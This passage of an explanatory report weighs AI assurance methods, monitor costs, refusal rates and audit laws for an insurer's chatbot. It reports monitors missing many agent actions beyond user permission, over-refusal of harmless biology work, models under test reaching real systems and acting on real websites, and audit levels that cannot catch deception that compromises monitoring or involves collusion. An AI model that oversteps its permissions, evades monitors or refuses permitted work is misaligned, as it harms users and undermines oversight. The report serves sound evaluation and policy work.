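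The check that uses less compute can be a probe, a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, to detect "high-stakes" interactions. In these, the text suggests that significant harm could follow, as in a request for medical advice. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the training examples and labelled the six test collections, which included medical records and dialogues.

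At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. On a broader measure of accuracy, the probe matched medium-sized language models with about a millionth of the computation. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models should work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They consider the probe more promising as a first filter, where a false alarm only leads to some extra computation.

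To combine the probe with a language model, they ranked all the cases by probe score, sent those closest to the middle to the language model, and averaged the two scores. The combination typically matched a language model's accuracy with a half to a third of the computation. With one fine-tuned monitor of 8 billion parameters, the combination did as well as the monitor alone while sending it only 40% of cases. The combination came close to the strongest monitor, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, but did not beat it, and used much less computation.

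The middle of the ranking is a good place to look for doubtful cases in these test sets because half of the examples are high-stakes. If only 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, the middle would be almost all ordinary requests, and a team would do better to send the highest-scoring requests to the larger model. The larger model may also do no better than the probe on cases where the probe's score is doubtful. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) warns that some of these calls waste computation, and that replacing the probe's score can make the result less safe. It proposes a method that decides case by case when to call the larger model, with a statistical guarantee on either the share of calls or the safety of the result.

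Probes also need access to the model's internals, which the insurer may not have. McKenzie and colleagues found that single words could mislead their probe, which rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes. Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered its rating of serious cases, which is worrying because some people play down their symptoms. As few as 32 labelled examples from the place of use improved the probe significantly, so a small sample of the insurer's own conversations could help a lot.

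Adding a second check usually lowers the detection rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates before and after the second stage of its classifier. The fast first stage, which errs on the side of blocking, wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff. The slower second stage, which rechecks flagged actions, cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 separate real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both stages could be between about 9% and 30%.

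A detection rate also depends on the cases in the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test of auto mode, with 128 scenarios that varied the scale and risk of the task. The classifier missed 81% of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 20% of the others. This is a second-hand account and the scenarios were artificial, but a buyer who had seen only the 17% would not be prepared for a miss rate this high on similar work.

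A second stage can be worth adding even if it loses some detections. Suppose the service with a million requests a day adds an automatic check to monitor A's alarms, and the check keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 95% of the false ones. Together, they catch about 86 harmful requests and leave about 500 false alarms, which take 29 staff hours to review. They catch more than monitor B with about half the staff time, and the expensive check runs on only 1% of the traffic.

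The team would have to measure those two rates on the alarms that A passes on, because those alarms may be harder than average. The two checks also need to make different mistakes, and Littlewood and Strigini's evidence on separately written programs suggests that building the checks separately does not guarantee this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that scores from a probe and a language-model classifier agreed less closely than scores from two language-model classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier improved detection more than combining two classifiers.

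### Computing costs and wrongful refusals in deployed systems

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, monitors that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original version added 23.7% to computing costs and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. The new version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compare four designs.

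| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Final version, with a probe as the first stage | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

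The final version's probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic for further checking, which is why the system needs so little compute. The improvement in refusals is less clear. The 0.38% refusal rate comes from an earlier study. In this comparison, the rate falls only from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate designs refuse less than the final one. The 0.05% includes every request the system would have refused during a month's trial alongside real traffic, so some of those requests may have been harmful. At a million requests a day, that rate would mean 500 refusals daily.

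Refusal rates can be much higher in specialist fields than the average over all traffic. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Claude models declined to assess biological sequences. Opus 4.8 declined 6.6% of the harmless sequences and 76% of the toxins, while Sonnet 5 declined 37.6% of the harmless ones and 83% of the toxins. Haiku 4.5 declined no sequences of either kind. A biologist who chose Sonnet over Opus would face almost six times as many wrongful refusals in return for a small gain in safety.

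Anthropic accepted a high rate of wrongful restrictions when it released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. When a safeguard triggers, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a rate of 100% on one benchmark that outside testers tried to run.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to keep the model from everyone for weeks or months. In terms of the base-rate example, Anthropic chose monitor A because h was very large, and it made each false alarm less disruptive by offering a weaker model instead of a refusal. In August, a retrained classifier cut these fallbacks by about 85%. In September, Anthropic still kept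 a wide margin around cybersecurity questions for the next version, Fable 5.1, whose safeguards trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

Users can report a wrongful restriction only if they know about it. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic ante quejas* (2026) reports that for the first two days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic also applied hidden restrictions to some questions about language-model research, to stop people from using the model to build rival systems. The company admitted that hiding them was a mistake and replaced them with visible notices. Without a notice, a user is likely to blame the model for a poor answer, so the safeguard's false alarm rate will look lower than it is.

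A newer method disrupts users less because it reviews conversations without blocking them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude adds a short safety assessment, hidden from the user, after each of its answers. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bengali news report, says the method adds under 2% to computing, compared with up to 16% for safeguards at OpenAI.

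The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both miss. It may also understate the benefit, because some cases matter more than others. If a tenth of the flagged conversations were high-priority and each did a hundred times as much harm as any other, self-assessment would find the conversations responsible for about 93% of the harm. It can't prevent all of that harm because, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, it only marks conversations for later investigation, and by then the user has the answer. The insurer could use such a method to find patterns of bad advice, but not to protect the first member who receives it.

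### Harm from the test itself

A method can also cause harm. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached real systems outside the test. In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company said these cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the incidents it had reported in July and September.

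Both companies paused some of their work after the incidents. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios reported the same month that OpenAI had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI said it would pause further training and testing that let its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only with additional safeguards.

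In a trade study, the team should subtract the expected harm of a method from the harm it averts. The expected harm is q × H, where q is the chance that an exercise causes an incident and H is the harm the incident would do. Few organisations will have a good estimate of q. If a supplier has run 30 similar exercises without an incident, the 3/n rule shows only that q is below about 10%. According to The Next Web, Anthropic dealt with similar uncertainty by raising one of its own risk ratings, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". A team can likewise allow for uncertainty by trying both a high and a low value of q and checking whether the ranking changes.

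Some of the hazard also appears as expense and delay. Isolated networks, monitoring, and staff who can stop the test all add to the price, and a pause of several weeks could leave the insurer with no result before its launch in eight weeks.

For a chatbot that only writes text, a benchmark run on a test copy has a q close to zero. If the chatbot can also book appointments, a red team might cancel a real patient's visit. The insurer could give the testers a separate copy with invented members. This would remove most of that risk but might hide faults that appear only with real records.

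## What laws and policies require of the choice

The insurer can drop a red team that averts too little harm for its price, but not an audit that the law requires. The trade study team therefore has to find out what each law, contract and public commitment requires before it scores any options.

### Methods, results and assessors

Some rules specify which assurance method to use. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, requires a yearly bias audit, and the city's rules give the formula the auditor must use. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing but does not specify the details.

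Other rules require a result but let the organisation decide how to demonstrate it. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require the largest AI developers to mitigate catastrophic risk adequately. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for not fixing a single testing method in law, because verifiers can then improve their methods. Rules like these leave the most to be decided by trade study, because they don't prescribe a method.

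A rule can also restrict who carries out the assessment. Under the AI Act, some biometric systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated for this work. A 2026 Connecticut law sets up a pilot for independent verification organisations. According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the state may approve up to five of them, and their certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely from liability. Even a skilled in-house red team can't satisfy a rule that requires an outside assessor.

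One law can combine these requirements. Local Law 144 specifies a method and requires an independent auditor, but sets no result the hiring tool must achieve. A team should therefore break each law into separate requirements and record the method, result, assessor and date for each.

### Constraints and the room they leave

A legal duty is normally a constraint on everything the organisation does, taken together. If an audit is required, every package of methods in the comparison has to include it, but the team shouldn't reject a monitor just because it isn't an audit. If the insurer had $100,000 and a required audit cost $60,000, the trade study would compare ways to spend the other $40,000. Because the audit would be part of the baseline, a benchmark that repeated its tests would add little.

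A company could instead weigh the fines against the cost of an audit. Local Law 144 sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. For a short hiring campaign, the fines might be lower than the cost of an audit, but this comparison leaves out lawsuits, lost contracts and any harm to applicants. If the company chose the fines, the trade study would also record its decision to break the law.

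When lawyers can't say for certain whether a law applies, the team can run the comparison with and without the constraint it would impose. If the same package comes first both times, the legal doubt doesn't affect the choice. If the result changes, legal advice is probably the next thing to pay for.

Even a strict duty usually leaves some discretion over the depth of testing. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probability thresholds that they set in advance and that suit the system's purpose, but it doesn't specify numbers. By the 3/n rule, a provider that chose a failure rate of 1 in 100 would need only a hundredth of the trials that the insurer's 1 in 10,000 requires, but it would have to justify that choice.

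Companies also have some choice in how often they assess a system. If a company changes its chatbot every month, a yearly audit examines only one version in twelve. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, warns that certification at a single point in time fails for systems that change between measurements. Even though the law requires only the audit, the company can add a cheap benchmark after every change.

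Companies may have the most discretion in choosing an assessor. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to outside assessment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has an interest in stricter standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* also reports that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing methodology.

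### The EU's two conformity routes

The AI Act treats two main groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists laws on products such as lifts and medical devices, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of one of these products. The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market.

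Under internal control, the procedure in Annex VI, the provider assesses conformity itself, without an outside party. It verifies its quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can request the training and test data, ask for more evidence and run its own tests. If those steps aren't enough, it can ask for access to the model, including its parameters. A provider that passes receives a certificate, which lasts up to four years for an Annex III system. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

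The unofficial guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* sets out who uses which route. Internal control covers every Annex III use except biometrics. Providers of biometric systems can also use it if they apply harmonised standards, which are European technical standards recognised in the EU's Official Journal. If they don't apply those standards, or none exist, they need a notified body. Annex I products follow the procedure for their own sector, which may involve an outside assessor.

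The Act therefore doesn't require an independent audit for every high-risk system. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can do its own assessment, while one that sells emotion recognition may need a notified body. Because the Act doesn't require the first company to hire an outside auditor, the company should judge any outside audit by the evidence it adds.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It moved the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A team working from the old deadlines might reject a thorough but slow method that it now has time to use, though a system could still do the same harm in the meantime.

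General-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, have separate rules that have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools and document their adversarial testing. The EU's Code of Practice for these models specifies when independent assessment is necessary (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show compliance in some other way.

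### State laws, the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

US states differ on whether outsiders must check frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but does not require them to hire any.

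New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these requirements aren't enough because internal teams face pressure to avoid findings that would be expensive to act on. One of its examples is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while also consulting for it.

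Two California bills from 2025 deal with assessors. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Legislators have amended both bills, so a company should check their current text and status before basing plans on either.

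The White House accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and have a board committee oversee the arrangement.

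According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies later agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by that date.

In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A finding that the controls work as intended is weaker than a finding that the model is safe. If a company designs a monitor to catch 40% of dangerous requests and it does, an auditor could truthfully give a favourable opinion while 60% of those requests got through. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that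 outside evaluators have no uniform rules to work from and often have less power than the companies they assess.

The FRONTIER Act would turn some of these promises into law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its sponsors introduced it on 23 July to set national standards for audits, transparency, incident reporting and risk assessment. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from amuse on X, an opinion newsletter wary of the bill, describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo annual independent audits of whether they follow it. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a verification organisation licensed by the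 Department of Commerce.

The annual auditor would check whether the company follows its framework, while the licensed verifier would judge whether the framework, if followed, keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low. A company that follows a weak framework could therefore pass the audit and fail the verification. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants government reviewers to examine the most advanced models because he thinks third-party audits alone are not enough.

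The bill had not reached a vote by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that one sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, his co-author on the bill, was rewriting it and might go ahead without him. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

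The rewrite would also change the bill's effect on state law. According to Saxena, the sponsors intended the original to bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Trahan's new version would override only less stringent state laws, so Illinois's annual audit requirement might remain in force. A developer in Illinois would be wise to plan for the audit in the meantime.

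| Rule | Who must act | Method or result required | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III uses except biometrics | Providers of high-risk systems | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, biometrics | Providers of high-risk systems | Internal control with harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Annex I products | Providers of AI that is, or is part of, a regulated product | The sector's own procedure | 2 August 2028 |
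| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model developers | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | August 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Annual independent audit | 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework and incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 (early version) | Developers that seek certification | Certification by a designated private body | 2025 bill, check status |
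| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Enrolment with the state | 2025 bill, check status |
| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Internal controls, internal checks, outside assessment, board oversight | Auditor by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, by size | Annual audits for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for the largest | Not yet law |
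| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | Annual independent bias audit with a published summary | Enforced since July 2023 |

Most of these rules apply to companies that develop AI systems, while the insurer only buys access to a model. But the insurer could take on a provider's duties if it put its own name on a high-risk system in the EU. Annex III covers AI that assesses risk or sets prices for health insurance, which the chatbot doesn't do. It also covers emergency patient triage. A chatbot that judges how urgent a member's symptoms are might come close to triage, but one that shows the same emergency number to everyone with symptoms probably wouldn't. The simpler design is easier to test and may also avoid some legal duties.

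### One product, several assessments

A single certificate may cover only part of a product. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes that the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced in October 2026. The first assesses high-risk biometric systems by the Annex VII procedure. The second tests applications built on large language models, the models behind most chatbots. The third examines how well a company manages the risks of a particular AI product, using the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 and guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

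Suppose the insurer adds a telephone version of its chatbot that infers from callers' voices whether they are angry. The voice analysis is emotion recognition, so the biometric scheme would be relevant in the EU. The performance scheme could test the chatbot's answers, and the risk scheme could examine how the insurer finds and controls the product's hazards. BSI also certifies organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI across a whole company. If the insurer passed all four assessments, each would support a different claim.

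When BSI launched its biometric assessment, it was still seeking designation as a notified body, so the service could help companies prepare but couldn't provide the legal certificate. DEKRA, a competitor, had accreditation from the Dutch authorities for the same type of assessment but had not announced a designation either. A buyer that needs an Annex VII certificate should make the assessor's designation a constraint, because even an excellent report from an undesignated firm won't satisfy the Act.

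The performance scheme is closest to the insurer's problem, but it may miss the main hazard, which is a reply that discourages someone from seeking urgent care. The scheme can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of toxic language. "Your plan covers a visit to your doctor on Monday" could pass all of these tests and still be dangerous to someone with chest pain. The insurer would have to ask BSI to test for this hazard, or test for it some other way.

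Biometric Update suggests checking what an assessment covers, which requirements it uses, who performs it and what the certificate will be recognised for. A trade study can record the answers for each option. These answers often show that services with similar names aren't interchangeable.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 provides some evidence on whether legally requiring audits produces assurance. It bars employers in the city from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

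The auditor calculates an impact ratio for groups defined by sex and by race or ethnicity. A group's ratio is the share of its members that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group it selects at the highest rate. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24/0.30, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and comply. The audit need not cover age or disability, or check whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

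For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, which leaves employers a lot of room to decide that theirs is exempt. The study calls this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell a missing audit from one that the law never required.

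Almost all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with poor results may have withheld them or stopped using the tool. Suppose 25 of 100 tools have ratios below 0.8, and employers publish all the good results but only one in five of the bad ones. The public would see 75 good results and five bad ones, so 94% of the published audits would show a good result. A buyer who compared hiring tools by their published audits would learn little about the tools that had none.

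Enforcement was weak too. A New York State Comptroller review published in December 2025 examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. If all 17 were real and included the department's case, the department found about 6% of them.

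The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in that period. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of the calls. Applicants also can't easily complain about a tool they don't know exists, and few employers in the 2024 study had posted the notice that would tell them.

These findings are evidence about the law's scope and enforcement more than about bias audits themselves. A careful audit can still reveal a biased tool, but neither the law's existence nor an employer's claim of compliance is good evidence that a particular tool is fair. If the city required employers to register every tool they use, including those they consider exempt, researchers would at least know how many audits to expect.

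### The case for legal minimums and the ways mandates go wrong

Supporters of mandatory assessment can answer that a weak law is a reason to write a better one. If audits are optional, a company that skips one can launch sooner and more cheaply than a careful competitor. A legal minimum removes that advantage. It also gives assessors steady customers, and so a reason to train staff and develop methods.

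The growth of the market fits this argument. When auditors founded a professional association in December 2023, Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) counted only a handful of reputable firms in the field. By late 2026, Biometric Update named several large certification companies offering AI services, including BSI, DEKRA, SGS and TÜV SÜD. Laws aren't the only possible cause. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them, and such buyers would create some demand even without legal requirements. The think tank interface, which wants European governments to support outside assessment, quotes an estimate that the AI assurance market will reach $276 billion a year by 2030, but the audits could still be poor even if the market grows that large.

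Koivula and Tlaie use Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as a model. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. This is good evidence that independent inspection can grow into a trusted system, but weaker evidence for mandates, because the business owners started the association themselves. Insurance also gave them a financial reason to want honest inspections. Under most current proposals, AI developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them, so LawAI proposes mandatory insurance for developers on similar grounds.

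The most direct criticism comes from *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights non-profit. CDT accepts that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring expertise that a developer lacks. But it warns that assessors still struggle to build tests that measure what they are meant to measure, that it is hard to predict how people will use a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A legislature may therefore require a method before anyone knows how well it works.

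A companion analysis, CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), describes how a badly designed assessment system can fail. Such a system may overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT gives the example of Local Law 144, which it considers too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour. A legal defence for certified companies could protect them more than the public if the certificate were easy to get, because an injured person would face a stronger defence even though the product was no safer.

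According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), CDT also warns that companies may capture the assessment system or use its requirements as "regulatory moats" that keep out smaller competitors. It notes that industry proposals focus on catastrophic risk and may miss harm to civil rights. The insurer faces a similar gap, because an audit of whether its vendor's model helps with biological weapons doesn't test how the model answers a member with chest pain.

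The amuse on X newsletter warns that a shortage of licensed verifiers could delay new companies, even if every verifier were competent and honest. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office examine the market's capacity and independence each year, which would reveal a shortage but not increase the number of verifiers.

The two sides disagree mainly about what happens after a weak mandate passes. Supporters expect regulators and assessors to improve it, while critics expect the companies that benefit from it to defend it. The evidence from Local Law 144 so far fits the critics' view, but it comes from one city's law with low fines and little enforcement, and Illinois's audits won't begin until 2028.

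In the meantime, a team can score legal value and safety value separately in its trade study. If a large employer will buy the insurer's health plans only if the chatbot has a BSI certificate, the certificate meets an obligation and may be worth as much as the contract. The insurer should still give it no credit for preventing dangerous advice until it knows whether BSI's tests would have caught any.

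## Money, time, access and skill

Even a method that satisfies every rule and prevents real harm is useless to the insurer if it costs too much, takes too long or needs access the insurer can't get. A team can estimate most of what determines feasibility: price, calendar time, depth of access, staff skill, computing cost and upkeep.

### What to measure

The cost of a method includes the supplier's fee and the hours the insurer's own staff spend on it. Calendar time runs from the decision to use the method to the day the team can act on a result, and is usually much longer than the test itself. If launch is eight weeks away and a red team needs three weeks for the contract, one to set up accounts, three to test and one to write its report, engineers have no time to fix anything before launch.

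Testers can have three broad levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sees only the system's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals and documents, and white-box access covers all internals, including the model's weights. The insurer can't grant grey-box or white-box access itself, because the internals belong to the vendor.

The skill a method needs is easier to estimate as hours from a particular kind of person than as general expertise. The insurer needs clinicians who can judge whether an answer would delay care, and it may have only one free for ten hours a week.

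Upkeep depends on how much of the work someone must repeat after a model update. A simple formula for the first year is

cost = S + (1 + u)(L + K)

where S is the one-off cost of setting up, u is the number of updates after launch, L is the staff cost of each round and K is its computing cost. Suppose clinicians charge $20,000 to write the 2,000-question benchmark, and each round then takes $2,000 of staff time and $40 of computing. A red team needs no set-up but charges $30,000 a round, including computing. At launch the two differ little, at $22,040 and $30,000. If the vendor updates the model every month and the insurer repeats each method every time, the benchmark costs about $46,500 over the year and the red team $390,000. Testing every third update would cut the red team's bill to $150,000 but leave eight updates that no red team has examined.

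### The four AI Assurance Levels

Price, time and access tend to rise together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor checks rather than takes on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Can't detect | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Rough price |
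|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several model versions, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, concealment | Already possible | $300,000 to $600,000 |
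| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, safety cases, past incidents, staff interviews | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or collusion | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
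| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the prices loose estimates "with very high uncertainty", and give one figure for AAL-3 and AAL-4 together even though AAL-4 requires much more work. The figures are good enough to separate a $300,000 option from a $3 million one, but not to judge whether a particular quote is fair. The dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

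The levels also require different people. One evaluation organisation or a small team can carry out an AAL-1 audit. AAL-2 requires accredited evaluators, perhaps with subcontractors for fields such as biosafety. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors paid by someone other than the company. AAL-4 probably needs government involvement and may need security clearances. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

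Audits at every level need upkeep, because a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors can review slow-moving things such as governance at intervals, hold extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. A low-level audit with no follow-up is cheap partly because nobody keeps its conclusions up to date.

### What the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 buys

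At these prices, moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 costs at least $400,000 to $700,000 more. An AAL-1 auditor runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities and reads what the company provides, but relies heavily on the company's statements about everything else. An AAL-2 auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It reruns a sample of the company's internal evaluations, compares release decisions with the written policy, and interviews staff from several departments about how they make decisions in practice. It also checks that the model it tested is the one customers use.

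At AAL-1, assessors might therefore be able to conclude that a three-week test through the company's interface found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they could also conclude that the company's own test results are reproducible and that managers followed the release procedure.

Whether AAL-2 is worth the extra money over AAL-1 depends on how likely the company is to have departed from its policy. Suppose there is a 20% chance that its practice differs seriously from its documents. AAL-1 can't detect such a gap, so a clean AAL-1 report leaves the chance at 20%. If AAL-2 would detect the gap 70% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 7%. The AAL-2 auditor has a 14% chance of finding a gap, so the extra $400,000 to $700,000 pays for itself only if finding and repairing one is worth about $3 million to $5 million. The 70% detection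 rate is invented because nobody has published a measured rate for either level.

AAL-2 is much less useful to a team that worries mainly about deliberate fraud. The auditor assumes that the areas it samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it, so the extra money mostly buys protection against carelessness.

### Why deeper access is hard to arrange

*All Science Papers*, a page from the AI safety evaluation lab Apollo Research, includes a 2024 summary of the case for white-box techniques. These techniques let an evaluator look for the cause of a behaviour as well as observe it, which gives more confidence in a claim of safety. For some claims, evaluators also need a version of the model without its safeguards, since only that version shows how bad the outcome could be if the safeguards failed.

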